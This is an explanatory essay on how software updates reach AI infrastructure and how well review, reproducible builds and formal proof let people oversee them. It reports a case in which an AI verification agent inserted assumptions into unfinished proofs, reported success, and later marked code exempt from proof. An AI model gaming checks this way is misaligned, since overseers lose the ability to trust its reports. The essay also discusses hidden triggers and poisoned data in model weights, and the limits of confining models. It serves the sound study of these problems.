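# Opaque software updates and human oversight of the infrastructure AI runs on

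## How software reaches a machine and who checks it

A software update changes programs already installed on a computer. Publishers issue updates to repair faults, close security holes and add features. The update channel, the route new software takes from its publisher to a machine, often works without any action by the recipient. Phones, office laptops and the data centres that train and run AI models all depend on such channels.

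Users once had to hear of a fix, download it and run it themselves. Most never did, so their machines stayed vulnerable long after the publisher had a fix ready. Microsoft switched automatic updating on by default in 2004, with Service Pack 2 for Windows XP, and the practice spread. Professionals were not much more diligent than home users. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) cites earlier studies in which developers who had locked their program to one version of an outside component often failed to update it, even when that version had a known vulnerability. Automatic updating was a reasonable answer to this problem, and any criticism of it has to take that into account.

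Human oversight of updates consists of the abilities to know what software will run, to refuse it, and to reverse it afterwards. A company may have some of these abilities without the others. For example, it may be able to roll back a release that nobody there has read, or it may understand a release but be unable to refuse it. Opaque software weakens the ability to know most. Software is opaque when the people relying on it cannot work out how it behaves by reading it, because it is closed, compiled (translated into machine instructions), learned from data or too large.

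### From a developer's edit to someone else's machine

Suppose a company runs a logging tool beside its AI model, and the tool uses a small JavaScript library to format dates. A developer finds a bug in the library and edits twenty lines to fix it. She can see all twenty, though AI now writes much new code and may have written these lines too. She trusts her own tools and any outside code the library calls without checking them.

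She then opens a pull request, which is a proposed change to a codebase, submitted for others to check before it is merged. Anyone can look at it if the project is open source, but only colleagues can if the code is internal to a company. The page shows the lines removed and added and a few lines around them, but not most of the program.

Next, in code review, someone other than the author checks the change before it is merged. The reviewer may run the tests, ask questions and demand a rewrite, or may simply approve the change. A substantive review is a human review that includes a written comment, whereas a silent approval leaves no sign of what the reviewer read. Either way, the reviewer judges only the change and trusts the rest of the codebase. An audit examines existing software as a whole to find out what it does and whether it is safe, but far fewer projects pay for one.

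Large projects add more people to the chain. The Linux kernel is the core of the operating system on most data-centre servers, and TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo* describes how a typical recent fix gets into it. AI tools report a bug, a human writes the fix, the maintainer of that part of the kernel accepts it, and Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, merges it into the main copy. Under the kernel's policy on AI assistants, described in TNW's *Torvalds joked that AI made Linux 7.3-rc2 this big, and nobody checked*, contributors declare AI help in a tag, and only a human may add the line certifying the code's origin. That line establishes who is responsible for a change, but is weaker evidence that the person understood it.

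After the merge, a build server fetches the source, runs a compiler or packaging tool and produces the file that users download. Hardly anyone looks at this step. The output is often machine code or compressed text that people can read only with great effort, so users trust that the server used the reviewed source and that nobody tampered with the result. Two techniques reduce the need for that trust. Provenance is a verifiable record of who built the software, from what source and by what steps. A reproducible build produces a bit-for-bit identical program whenever anyone repeats it from the same source, so anyone who doubts a file can rebuild it and compare the two.

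The publisher signs the update file with a secret cryptographic key, and the receiving machine checks the signature automatically. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed exactly this file, but not that it is safe. The signature will still be valid if a harmful change passed review or if a thief signed the file with a stolen key.

The signed file goes to a package registry, a public store from which programs download their dependencies, the outside software they need. Dependencies usually have dependencies of their own. The main registries are npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. *Small World with High Risks* (Zimmermann, Staicu et al., 2019) reports that anyone with an npm account could publish a package with a single command. Nobody systematically vetted the code, and npm did not require a link to a public source repository. An attacker with a stolen account could therefore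 publish a package that differed from its public source code.

Installation is the last step, and it may involve no human at all. Developers usually state a range of acceptable versions for each dependency. In npm's notation, "^1.2.0" covers everything from 1.2.0 up to, but not including, 2.0.0. npm writes such ranges by default and fetches the newest release that fits. A security repair numbered 1.2.1 therefore reaches users at their next installation, and so does a malicious release with the same number. A cautious developer can pin a dependency to one exact version, and He and colleagues found that more developers have done so since about 2020. But pinning covers only the dependencies that a developer names directly. In the example, the company can pin the logging tool, but the tool's maintainers decide which versions of the date library it accepts. A lock file records the exact version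 of every package in use, so it also fixes the indirect dependencies of a finished application until someone regenerates the file. Library maintainers cannot pass their own lock file on to the library's users.

New code may also run before anyone starts the program it belongs to. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), npm runs a package's installation scripts automatically and with the user's full privileges. Only 2.2% of packages have such scripts, but each script runs for every project that depends on its package. Once the application starts, every package in it has the same rights as the application, which on a server include access to files and the network.

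Timing is the main defence left at this point. The exposure window is the period when people can install a malicious release or attackers can exploit a known but unpatched flaw. Some organisations impose a waiting period, or dependency cooldown, between a release's publication and its installation. Removing a malicious package later restores the old code but cannot undo the theft of a password the package has already sent out.

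### The layers under an AI service

A person who types a question to an AI model relies on many such chains at once. The table runs from the hardware upwards.

| Layer | What it does | Can outsiders read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip firmware | Controls a device from beneath the operating system | Mostly no: makers ship it compiled |
| Drivers | Let the operating system use the hardware | Partly: many Linux drivers are open, while some graphics-chip software is closed |
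| Compilers | Translate source code into machine instructions | Partly: GCC and LLVM are open, parts of the tools for AI chips are not |
| Operating system | Shares out memory, processors and files | Linux yes, Windows no |
| Libraries | Supply common functions, such as PyTorch for training | Mostly yes |
| Serving software | Feeds requests to the model, as vLLM does | Often yes; providers' in-house systems no |
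| Monitoring tools | Record load, errors and output, as Prometheus does | Often yes; commercial products no |
| Model weights | The learned numbers that determine the model's answers | Some are public, but reading them does not reveal the behaviour |

Firmware is software stored in a device to control its hardware. It complicates oversight because it runs beneath the operating system, so an operator can read every line of Linux and still depend on closed code. Compilers raise a similar difficulty because reviewers read the source code, while the machine runs what the compiler produces from it.

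*The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) separates symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, whose logic people can inspect, from trained artifacts, such as model weights, whose behaviour nobody can infer from inspection alone. *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), a National Academies report on US military software, likewise concludes that ordinary code review gives auditors little evidence of whether a neural network is safe or reliable, because its behaviour depends on billions of parameters set by training.

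Reproducible builds do not work for model weights, because repeating a training run does not give identical weights. A checksum can confirm that a downloaded model is the file its publisher released but, as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, not that the documented training procedure produced it. Customers who use a model over the internet have even less control, since the provider can replace the model at the same address and they may be unable to return to an older version.

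### How much there is to read

Cesarano and Monperrus also measured a reference stack of 48 open-source projects that companies use to build and run AI systems. The projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies, which bring in 11,508 further packages, and the stack totals roughly 392 million lines of code. At one line a second, far faster than reviewers work, one person reading eight hours a day without a day off would need about 37 years to read it all. A given AI service may not use all 48 projects, so the total illustrates scale more than it describes any one company. But the total also leaves out closed firmware and drivers, because the stack contains only open-source projects.

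The Linux kernel is the best-documented component. Version 7.3 came out on 18 October 2026 with 41,019,555 lines, of which 30,962,306 were code and the rest comments and blanks, according to Phoronix's *Linux 7.4 Merge Window Saw Nearly 20k Commits*. Totals vary with the counting method. OSTechNix counted every line in an early version of 7.2 and got 43.2 million. *Lines by C vs Rust* (daroc, 2026) gives 19.2 million for version 6.19, counting only lines of C that were neither blank nor comments.

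The rate of change matters more to reviewers than the total. Linuxiac's *Linux Kernel 7.3 Is Out with New FailFS, Scheduler Changes, and More* reports 18,765 changes from 3,021 developers for the 7.3 release, 807 of them first-time contributors. Corbet's *Development statistics for 6.19* (2026) reports 14,344 changes from 2,141 developers for version 6.19, eight months earlier. Releases come about every nine weeks, so the rate rose from under 230 changes a day to nearly 300.

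This growth is recent. The merge window is the period, usually two weeks, in which Torvalds accepts new work for the next release. From 2012 until the middle of 2026, he accepted between 10,000 and 15,000 changes in most windows, with no steep trend, according to Phoronix's *The Linux 7.4 Merge Window Is Easily The Largest In Kernel History*. He accepted 16,267 for 7.3 and at least 19,671 for 7.4, whose window closed on 1 November 2026. Torvalds attributes the increase mostly to work prompted by AI tools, according to It's FOSS's *Linux 7.4’s Merge Window is Huge*, and adds that developers may have hurried to get changes into a version they expect to receive long-term support. Line counts somewhat exaggerate the burden, because about a third of the 7.4 patch consisted of hardware definitions for AMD graphics chips, which Torvalds tells people to ignore.

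Even so, some reviewers say they are behind. Jakub Kicinski, who maintains the kernel's networking code, called his team "completely overwhelmed" in remarks quoted in Open Source Watch's *Linux 7.3 is the biggest kernel ever*. The team already uses several leading AI models to help review patches, but he cautioned that they "can only do so much".

Researchers still cite a finding by Zimmermann and colleagues, based on data ending in April 2018, that someone who installs an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 other packages and 39 maintainers, the people with the right to publish new versions. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (Arafat, 2025) examined 50 popular projects from each of ten registries and found a mean of 83.7 dependencies for npm and 10.2 for PyPI. Arafat included packages that only a project's developers need, so the similarity between the two npm figures isn't evidence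 that the number has stayed the same. Neither Arafat nor the other recent counts cover maintainers.

Average dependency counts are also misleading, because some packages have far more dependencies than most. In a sample of 10,000 popular npm packages, with data to September 2023, He and colleagues found a median of 3 direct and 11 indirect dependencies in production, but a mean of about 66 indirect ones. Finished applications have far more. Among 10,000 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, the medians were 11 direct and 150 indirect dependencies, or 848 indirect when development tools were included. The GitHub projects are closer to what an AI company runs.

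For Python, *PyPitfall* (2025) covered 378,573 PyPI packages and reported a mean of 2.6 direct and 129.6 indirect dependencies. The indirect figure is far higher than Arafat's 10.2, at least partly because *PyPitfall* counts a package again for each additional dependency path that leads to it. Arafat's figure is the better guide to how many distinct packages a popular Python project pulls in.

*Detecting and Characterizing Low and No Functionality Packages in the NPM Ecosystem* (2025) reports that the npm registry grew from about 800,000 packages in February 2019 to over 3.5 million in July 2025. Reviewers don't need to read all of them to reduce the risk, because so many packages depend on the same few. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated that vetting new releases of the 300 most influential packages would halve the risk from malicious code. This shared dependence also means that an attacker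 needs only a few accounts to reach most of the registry.

### The claim in three steps

The claim that opaque infrastructure is growing more dangerous starts from the fact that more of what people do depends on software they did not write and that is delivered automatically. This reliance is not a harm in itself, since repairs arrive through the same channel as bad releases.

The next step in the argument is that people cannot read code changes as fast as they arrive. Reading speed stays roughly constant while the volume of changes rises, so the share of code that any human has understood before it runs must fall unless many more people review it. But there are other ways to learn what a program does. Tests catch many faults, and formal verification, a machine-checked proof that a program meets a written specification, can rule out whole classes of them. How far this step holds depends on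 how much these methods can replace human reading.

A hardware overhang is installed computing power that a later software advance could use immediately. If ordinary machines are fast enough to run capable AI, a faulty or malicious update could change how an AI system behaves, or install one where there was none, on every machine the update channel reaches, before anyone has refused the update. For this to happen, someone must also be able to reach many machines through a shared channel, and the operators must be slow to notice or unable to reverse the update.

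## What theory and proof can establish about a program

People cannot read every change, so the natural substitute is a program that checks other programs. Henry Gordon Rice showed in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that no such checker can be right about every program. Engineers can still prove a great deal about particular programs, and AI has greatly reduced the work this takes since 2025.

### Rice's theorem

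By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly determine for every program whether it behaves in a given way when it runs, unless the question is trivial, meaning that the answer is the same for all programs. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever send a password to an outside address. The theorem does not cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains the word "password", which a simple search can settle.

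The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to determine whether a given program will eventually stop or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no procedure can do this in every case. If some procedure H could, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then runs forever if H's answer is "stops", and stops if H's answer is "runs forever". When D is given its own text, it does the opposite of H's answer, so H is wrong about D.

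Rice showed that a perfect checker of behaviour would also solve the halting problem. Suppose a company sells a tool that can tell, for every program, whether it ever sends the password file to an outside address. Take any program A and any input x, and write a new program T with two steps:

1. Run A on x in a sealed simulation and discard the output.
2. Send the password file to an outside address.

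T reaches step 2 only if A stops on x, so T leaks the file exactly when A stops. Nobody has to run T. Giving its text to the company's tool would reveal whether A stops on x, and this would work for every A and every x. Turing proved that impossible, so the tool cannot exist. The same construction works for any other behaviour that some programs have and others lack, with that behaviour in step 2. (If a program that runs forever and does nothing already counts as having the property, the argument uses the opposite property.)

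Whether two programs behave identically is also a question about behaviour, so no general tool can determine whether an update changes what a program does.

The theorem rules out only a checker that handles every program, always finishes and never errs. Useful tools lack at least one of these properties. Virus scanners miss some harmful programs. The Rust compiler instead rejects some safe code, because it accepts ordinary code only if it can establish that the code uses memory safely. A company that wants to control what runs on its machines can accept false rejections, because the publisher can rewrite the program until the checker accepts it.

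The company can also leave it to the publisher to find a proof and send it with the program. Finding a proof may take years, but Rice's theorem doesn't prevent a small program from checking one, because the checker only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones.

The theorem is about idealised computers with unlimited memory. A real machine has finite memory, so without outside input it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself forever. In principle, an observer could wait to see which happens. But a single kilobyte of memory has 8,192 bits and 2^8192 possible states, a number with more than 2,400 digits. Engineers search every state of small designs, such as a communication protocol, but they cannot do this for a whole operating system.

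### How settings multiply

Testing runs into the same growth much earlier. A program with n independent on/off settings has 2^n configurations, so 30 settings give about 1.07 billion. At a thousand tests a second, trying each one once would take about twelve days. Ten more settings multiply the total by 1,024, so the tests would take almost 35 years.

Testing works much better in practice than these totals suggest, because most settings do not affect one another. Eight well-chosen configurations cover all four on/off combinations of every pair of the 30 settings, so a fault that depends on two settings takes few tests to find. But a fault that occurs only when ten settings each have a particular value shows up in just one configuration in 1,024.

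Someone who hides a fault on purpose can make it far rarer. If harmful code runs only when a particular 64-bit number arrives, a random test has about one chance in 18 billion billion of triggering it. Tools that record which lines ran during testing may reveal code that never ran, but someone then has to read it. A proof can cover every value of the setting or the number at once by treating it as an unknown.

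### Thompson's compiler

Anyone who checks a program by reading, testing or proving its source code assumes that the machine runs what the source prescribes. Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, challenged that assumption in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). He started from the fact that programmers usually write a compiler in the language it compiles, so an older version of the compiler builds the new one.

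A harmless example is `\v`, which C programmers write for the vertical tab, a control character. To add `\v` to a compiler, its developers first have to write in the compiler's source that it means character number 11. Once they have built and installed that version, they can replace the 11 in the source with `\v`, because the installed compiler already translates it. The number then no longer appears in the source, but each later compiler still gets it from the compiler that built it.

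Thompson hid a back door in the same way:

1. He changed the compiler so that, whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a secret password that would open any account.
2. He added another change so that, whenever the compiler compiled its own source, it put both changes into the result.
3. He built this compiler, installed it and restored the original source.

Anyone who now reads the source of the login program or the compiler will find nothing wrong. Rebuilding both from clean source doesn't help, because the installed compiler puts the back door into each new copy. Thompson drew a pessimistic lesson from this: "Perhaps it is more important to trust the people who wrote the software." The idea for the attack was older. *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a later paper on defences, cites a 1974 security evaluation of the Multics operating system by Paul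 Karger and Roger Schell.

### Checking a build by repeating it

David A. Wheeler found a way to test for Thompson's attack without trusting the compiler's makers. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, assumes that the tester has the suspect compiler, the source from which it supposedly built itself, and a second compiler of different origin. The test then goes as follows:

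1. Compile the suspect's source with the second compiler. The result is a new compiler, whose machine code differs from the suspect's because a different tool produced it. It should nevertheless behave as the source prescribes.
2. Compile the same source again, this time with the new compiler. An honest suspect follows the same translation rules, so this run should produce exactly the suspect's own bytes.
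3. Compare the output with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the suspect contains Thompson's back door, the files differ, because nothing in steps 1 and 2 would have inserted it. The second compiler can have faults and even back doors, as long as no back door would tamper with this source in the same way. An attacker would therefore have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in the same way. Wheeler proved the method sound under stated assumptions and tried it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a Lisp compiler corrupted for the test.

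A mismatch can occur without an attack, for example when a compiler writes the date into its output and so produces different bytes each time. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so someone still has to read the source or prove it harmless.

Reproducible builds let anyone apply the same comparison to ordinary software. To make this possible, the publisher records the exact versions of the compiler and other build tools, and removes accidental differences such as embedded dates, folder names and file-reading order. To go undetected, an attacker who has taken over the publisher's build server would also have to take over every rebuilder, because a single honest one would get a different file.

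Most source packages in Debian, a large Linux distribution, can now be built reproducibly. In October 2025, tests by Reproducible Builds, a project that promotes the method, found that 36,285 of the 37,679 source packages (96.3%) in Debian's coming release, "forky", were reproducible on ordinary PC processors. Another 761 (2.0%) gave different results, and most of the rest failed to build. The tests build each package twice and compare the results, so they show that a package can be reproduced, but not that the file Debian ships matches its source.

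Since 9 May 2026, Debian's software has blocked packages that fail a reproducibility check from entering "testing", the branch that becomes the next stable release, according to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*. The rule covers new packages and existing ones that stop being reproducible, according to the announcement, reprinted by longform.social. Packages already in testing that were never reproducible can apparently stay.

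If all the rebuilders use the same compromised compiler, they will get the same compromised file. Wheeler's test detects such a compiler, but only for people who run the test on it. Neither rebuilding nor Wheeler's test detects a back door in the public source.

### What signatures and records attest

A publisher can supply several other kinds of evidence with an update. The table sets out what each one establishes.

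| Evidence | What it attests | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Someone with the publisher's key signed exactly this file | The key may be stolen, or the signed code harmful |
| The Update Framework | This file belongs to the current set of releases that the repository's key holders approved | The key holders may have approved a harmful release |
| Provenance record | A named build service made the file from a given source by given steps | The source may be harmful, or an attacker may control the service |
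| Software bill of materials | The publisher lists these components and versions | The list may be incomplete, or a listed component harmful |
| Reproducible build | The file matches the source | The source or the shared compiler may be harmful |

The Update Framework, an open specification for update systems, defends against attacks that a plain signature does not stop. For example, someone who controls a download server can offer an old release with a known flaw, whose signature is still valid, or hide the existence of a fix. The Update Framework divides authority among several keys. A root key determines which other keys are trusted. A "targets" key signs the list of approved files, a "snapshot" key signs a record of which lists belong together, and a "timestamp" key signs a frequently renewed confirmation that this record is the latest. The receiving machine rejects expired records and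 any version older than one it has already seen. Operators can keep the most powerful keys offline and require several people to sign, so stealing one key from a server isn't enough to publish a malicious file.

These measures strengthen oversight. A company can refuse files without a valid signature or provenance record, and when someone discovers a flaw in a component, bills of materials show which machines need repair. But the measures establish where a file came from without showing what it does. Attackers have published malicious releases with valid credentials.

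### The seL4 proof

Formal verification directly proves that a program's behaviour matches its specification, a mathematical description of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input.

The best-known example is seL4, a microkernel, or minimal operating-system core. It divides memory and processor time among programs and lets them communicate, while drivers and file systems run outside it as ordinary programs. According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group that built it, the original kernel had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. The team verified 7,500 of the C lines with 200,000 lines of handwritten proof. The whole kernel took about 25 person-years, including design, documentation and much new research.

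In 2009 the team completed a proof of functional correctness, which shows that the C code does what the specification prescribes and nothing else. They later showed that, for some processors, the compiled machine code behaves as the C code does. The compiler therefore no longer has to be trusted, which meets Thompson's objection for this program. They also proved that the specification enforces security. A program running on seL4 cannot change another's data without permission, block its access to resources or learn its secrets, provided that the system has been set up correctly. Not every property holds for every processor and configuration.

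seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what remains outside. The proofs take for granted about 340 lines of assembly code on Arm and 1,200 lines of boot code. They assume that the hardware works as its model predicts, including the caches, and that devices able to write directly to memory do not overwrite the kernel. The argument about how the kernel's own memory accesses work relies partly on human judgement that the team found all the necessary conditions. The secrecy proof does not cover timing channels, through which one program can learn about another by measuring how long operations take.

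The record since then supports the method. The seL4 project reports no functional-correctness defect in verified code in more than 15 years of tests and use. This is the developers' own count, but they also report faults in configurations that nobody had verified, such as the version for several processor cores, and small faults in every kind of code or assumption that the proofs left out. An outside test of CompCert, a verified C compiler, gave a similar result. Researchers used six years of processor time trying to make it compile random programs incorrectly. In the optimising stages that the proof covers, they found none of the bugs they had found in every other compiler they tested.

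Such proofs were rare because they took so much work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts the effort of proving seL4 at 20 person-years, with 23 lines of proof and half a person-day for each line of code. He guesses that only a few hundred people in the world could do such work. At that rate, the 392 million lines of Cesarano and Monperrus's AI stack would take about 900,000 person-years. Reuse can reduce the effort within one project. According to a talk listed by seL4 (2025), the share of supported Arm platforms with a verified seL4 rose from 13% to 90% in a year, but this extended one proof to many similar machines, not to new kinds of software.

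### What AI has done to the cost

Early language models were poor at this work. OpenAI's GPT-4 proved only 20% of a test set of theorems from seL4, although nearly 40% of them have one-line proofs. By mid-2026, general coding agents, which write and run code on their own, could do much more without special training. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) described giving whole lemmas, the intermediate steps of a larger proof, to the commercial agent Claude Code and letting it write each proof without a prescribed method. *RAIN* (2026), which presents a specialised system, found that general agents already proved most of a sample of theorems from real verification projects, so the specialised system's main advantage was lower cost.

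Three projects of 2026 went further and had agents verify whole programs.

| Project | Code | Proof | Human effort | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years for the proof | The kernel does exactly what its specification prescribes |
| xv6 | 6,657 lines of C and assembly | 1.6 million lines | Two researchers, 102 days | The kernel keeps its internal rules, and several programs print only permitted output |
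| SafeJIT | About 6,500 lines of C | 485,000 lines | One researcher, four weeks | The program never crashes on any input |
| Ada/SPARK collection | 77,700 lines | 49,280 checks passed | About 16 hours' supervision for three of the modules | Mostly the absence of run-time errors |

xv6 is a small Unix-like system that MIT uses for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, verified its compiled machine code on a detailed model of a RISC-V processor, including several cores working at once, interrupts and power failures. The Claude subscriptions cost under $3,000, and the researchers also rented cloud machines. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, some of which could crash it. The two researchers are specialists in operating systems, and they planned the proof closely: their instructions to the agents came to 160,000 words.

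SafeJIT, a small JavaScript engine that generates machine code while it runs, took far less guidance. Attackers often break into web browsers through this kind of component. Ebner (2026) reports in *SafeJIT* that the agents received about 180 prompts, 68 of them variants of "Excellent work, please continue!" The agents wrote the program and the proofs, and one of them also wrote the paper. Ebner has not yet published the code or the proofs, so outsiders cannot check them. The theorem is also weaker than seL4's, because an engine that never crashes may still compute wrong answers.

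*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) contains the only direct comparison of labour. At the German security company secunet, a junior developer needed about six weeks to write and verify FrodoKEM, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. An AI agent needed about six hours of human supervision for comparable work. Philipp estimates from this that the agent reduced human labour by a factor of 20 to 40, but calls the comparison illustrative only. The estimate applies to proving that the program has no run-time errors such as overflows, which is a far more modest goal than proving that it encrypts correctly.

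Someone who changes a proved program may not have to redo the whole proof. Kaashoek and Zeldovich moved their proof of xv6 to a new version 26 times, and measured 25 of those moves. The median move took 35 minutes of agent time and two prompts, while the slowest took 12.2 hours because the code had gained a new check that changed the specification. A proof can therefore keep up with a stream of updates to a small kernel. Linux has over 4,000 times as much code and takes in nearly 300 changes a day, and none of these projects comes near that scale.

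Industry has begun to use proof on selected components. Slides from Lean (2026), the project behind the proof language that Ebner used, describe Microsoft engineers verifying SymCrypt, the company's cryptography library, in the Rust code that its programmers write. The slides quote one of the engineers as saying that the team verifies code faster than it can write it, though Lean has an interest in promoting such work. The draft European standard for operating systems under the Cyber Resilience Act now includes formal verification among its accepted safeguards, according to a talk listed by seL4 (2026).

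### The specification problem

The argument for proving software correct instead of reading its code is that a proof's validity does not depend on its author's honesty or skill. Nobody has to read the 1.6 million lines of AI-written proof for xv6, because a small checker goes through them and rejects any false step. A company could refuse every update without a valid proof, and the volume of new code would no longer matter as long as the publisher's agents could write proofs fast enough. Some writers go further and propose rebuilding critical infrastructure on verified software before advanced AI arrives.

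But people then have to get the specification right. The seL4 project itself warns that proofs establish "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean". A company that reads specifications instead of code may only have moved the problem to the specification, which an AI may also have written.

Philipp's collection has two examples. In FrodoKEM, the agent wrote a routine that packed two bits into each number, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. Every proof succeeded because the agent had proved only that the routine would not fail while running. Standard test values for the larger versions exposed the error. In a program for SSH, the protocol for logging in to remote machines, the agent swapped two fields in the formula for the encryption keys. Every proof succeeded despite the swap, because nobody had specified the order of the fields. The opening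 exchange with another machine also seemed to work, but the first encrypted message failed when the program was tested against OpenSSH, an independent implementation.

The model of the hardware can be wrong too. A processor may keep old instructions in a cache after a program writes new ones. SafeJIT therefore has to request that the cache be cleared, but it did not check whether the request succeeded. The proof still succeeded because Ebner's model of the computer had no instruction cache. The model had a similar error about where in memory the operating system might place data. An agent built on a different AI model found both weaknesses within minutes when Ebner had it review the assumptions. Once he corrected his model of the computer, the proofs failed at the faulty code. Kaashoek and Zeldovich systematically tested their hardware model against an emulator and two RISC-V processor designs,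 and found 35 discrepancies in 77 tests.

An agent may also weaken the check. When Philipp's agent could not complete some proofs, it inserted commands that made the prover accept the missing facts as assumptions, and it reported success. Human review caught this, and Philipp forbade the practice. The agent later marked pieces of code as exempt from proof instead. Philipp could not ban such exemptions outright, because some code needs them. Xv6's proof checker can list every unproved axiom behind a theorem, which makes added assumptions easier to spot, but a person still has to judge whether the theorem is worth proving.

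The strength of the objection depends on how much people must read to trust a proof. The theorem about xv6's output rests on 4,627 lines of definitions, plus 21,212 lines for the processor model and some standard libraries, which is more than the code it covers. Only 1,591 of those lines state what the system should print. The rest describe hardware and devices, and other proofs can reuse those descriptions. So the first proof saves no reading, but later proofs on the same hardware may save a lot. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, an August 2026 account of a chip design verified by one person with AI agents, similarly reports that AI has reduced the work of producing proofs but has not, by itself, reduced the work of trusting them.

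Some useful specifications are short because they forbid something rather than describe everything a program should do. For example, "never reads outside its own memory" applies to both a calculator and a web server. But nobody has a complete specification of a monitoring tool or a library for training neural networks, and much of what users want from such software, such as a clear display, is hard to state mathematically. Parts that each meet their specification can also fail when combined. Anjana Rajan, a former White House official for technology security, says in the seL4 summit programme that a system can stay unpredictable even when each component behaves as proven.

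Proof is therefore more practical for verifying the small programs that confine the large ones. The xv6 theorem guarantees that an unverified program run in a sandbox, a restricted environment, cannot damage the kernel or modify any files except those the user has already opened for it. seL4's security proofs support the same design. An operator could then install an update to a logging tool without reading it and still have a proven guarantee about what the tool can access. However, a sandbox cannot stop a program from misusing the permissions it has. Software that serves an AI model must see users' questions to answer them, and if its job includes altering text, it can also alter the answers.

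### Why model weights resist reading and proof

Model weights are even harder to understand than compiled code. An expert can translate machine code back into steps with a definite purpose, such as "compare these two numbers" or "open this file", but a single weight has no such purpose. Researchers can connect some patterns inside a network with recognisable ideas, but this does not prove that the network has no hidden behaviour elsewhere. Model updates are also harder to review, because retraining can change almost every weight, while a code update may change only twenty lines.

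The main obstacle to proof here is the number of possible inputs, not Rice's theorem. A model performs a fixed number of operations to compute its next word and then stops, so someone could in principle try every input. But a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word fragments has 10^100 possible prompts of only 20 fragments, and actual prompts are far longer. Tests therefore cover only a tiny share of possible prompts and can easily miss a hidden trigger phrase.

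Proof would avoid the counting, as it does for on/off settings, but it needs a mathematical statement to prove. Such statements sometimes exist for small networks. For example, researchers have proved that no slight change to a given image alters the label a network assigns to it. "Gives honest medical advice" has no such mathematical form. Engineers could verify that the serving software performs the prescribed arithmetic on exactly the published weights, which would rule out tampering between the file and the answer. This would not establish that the answer is good, because the weights determine the answer and nobody has a specification for them.

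Comparing builds fails too, because repeated training runs give different weights. A developer who retrained a model to check for poisoned training data would find a mismatch whether or not anyone had poisoned the data.

Operators can still confine a model, and proof can help them do it. A verified kernel could keep the model's programs away from files and networks they don't need. But a model that writes software has to be able to propose changes to it. Proposing a harmful change would not violate the model's permissions, so stopping the change depends on whoever reviews the pull request.

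## Experiments on how well people and machines review code

During code review, a person can still reject a change that has passed every automatic check. To measure how often reviewers notice a fault, researchers plant one in a piece of code and count how many reviewers report it. Records of ordinary reviews can't be used for this, because nobody knows how many faults the code contained. However, the best-known advice on how fast reviewers should read code comes from such records.

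### How fast people can read code

The usual advice is to review about 200 to 400 lines of code an hour. AgileConnection's *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever* describes one of the main sources of this advice, a study at the network-equipment maker Cisco. Over the ten months to May 2006, 50 developers reviewed every change to Cisco's conferencing software, completing 2,500 reviews that covered 3.2 million lines. Smart Bear Software analysed the data and sold the review tool the developers used, so it had a commercial interest in showing that such reviews work.

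The study's limit of 200 to 400 lines applies to a single review. Above 200 lines, reviewers found far fewer defects per thousand lines. The article recommends staying below 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, when concentration falls. A reviewer who follows this advice covers roughly 200 to 400 lines in a session, which may be how the limit per review became confused with the hourly rate. According to a passage from the study quoted on the blog mikeconley.ca, reviewers slower than 400 lines an hour found more defects than average. Above 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. Smart Bear's analysts suspected that anyone reading more than 1,000 lines an hour was not really looking at the code.

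These figures show that fast reading and few findings go together, but not that speed is the cause. The developers set their own pace, and people tend to hurry through simple or repetitive changes, which have fewer defects to find. *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections in Large Scale Software Development* had a stronger design, randomly assigning one, two or four reviewers across 88 inspections, but it did not vary their speed. The Cisco reviews averaged 1,280 lines each (3.2 million lines in 2,500 reviews), so developers must have exceeded the recommended size either often or by a wide margin.

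Defect counts are also a poor measure of security. In *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?*, Mäntylä and Lassenius classified 759 defects from 9 industrial and 23 student reviews. Three quarters of them did not affect the program's visible behavior, and fixing them only made the code easier to understand or change.

Still, the rates are good enough for a rough estimate. A codebase of 6.5 million lines is about a fifth the size of the Linux kernel. Reading it once would take people 16,250 hours at 400 lines an hour, or 32,500 hours at 200. At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 9 to 18 person-years. This assumes that people can read carefully all day. If a reviewer manages only two hours of careful reading in an eight-hour day, the range becomes 36 to 72 person-years.

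A large company could afford to do this once. But at the same rates, reviewing the 392 million lines of Cesarano and Monperrus's AI stack would take about 540 to 1,090 person-years, even if reviewers read carefully all day, and much of the code would change before they reached it.

### What reviewers miss

People miss serious flaws even in changes short enough to read properly. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change of about 140 lines, without mentioning security. One version put text from a user straight into a database query, a well-known flaw called SQL injection that lets an attacker add their own commands. The other did not check the size of a number, so users could gain by entering a negative one.

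Of the 80 people who received the SQL injection, 52 (65%) reported it. Only 14 of the 66 who received the missing check (21%) reported it. The researchers had also added an ordinary bug to see whether people were making an effort, and about half the participants found it.

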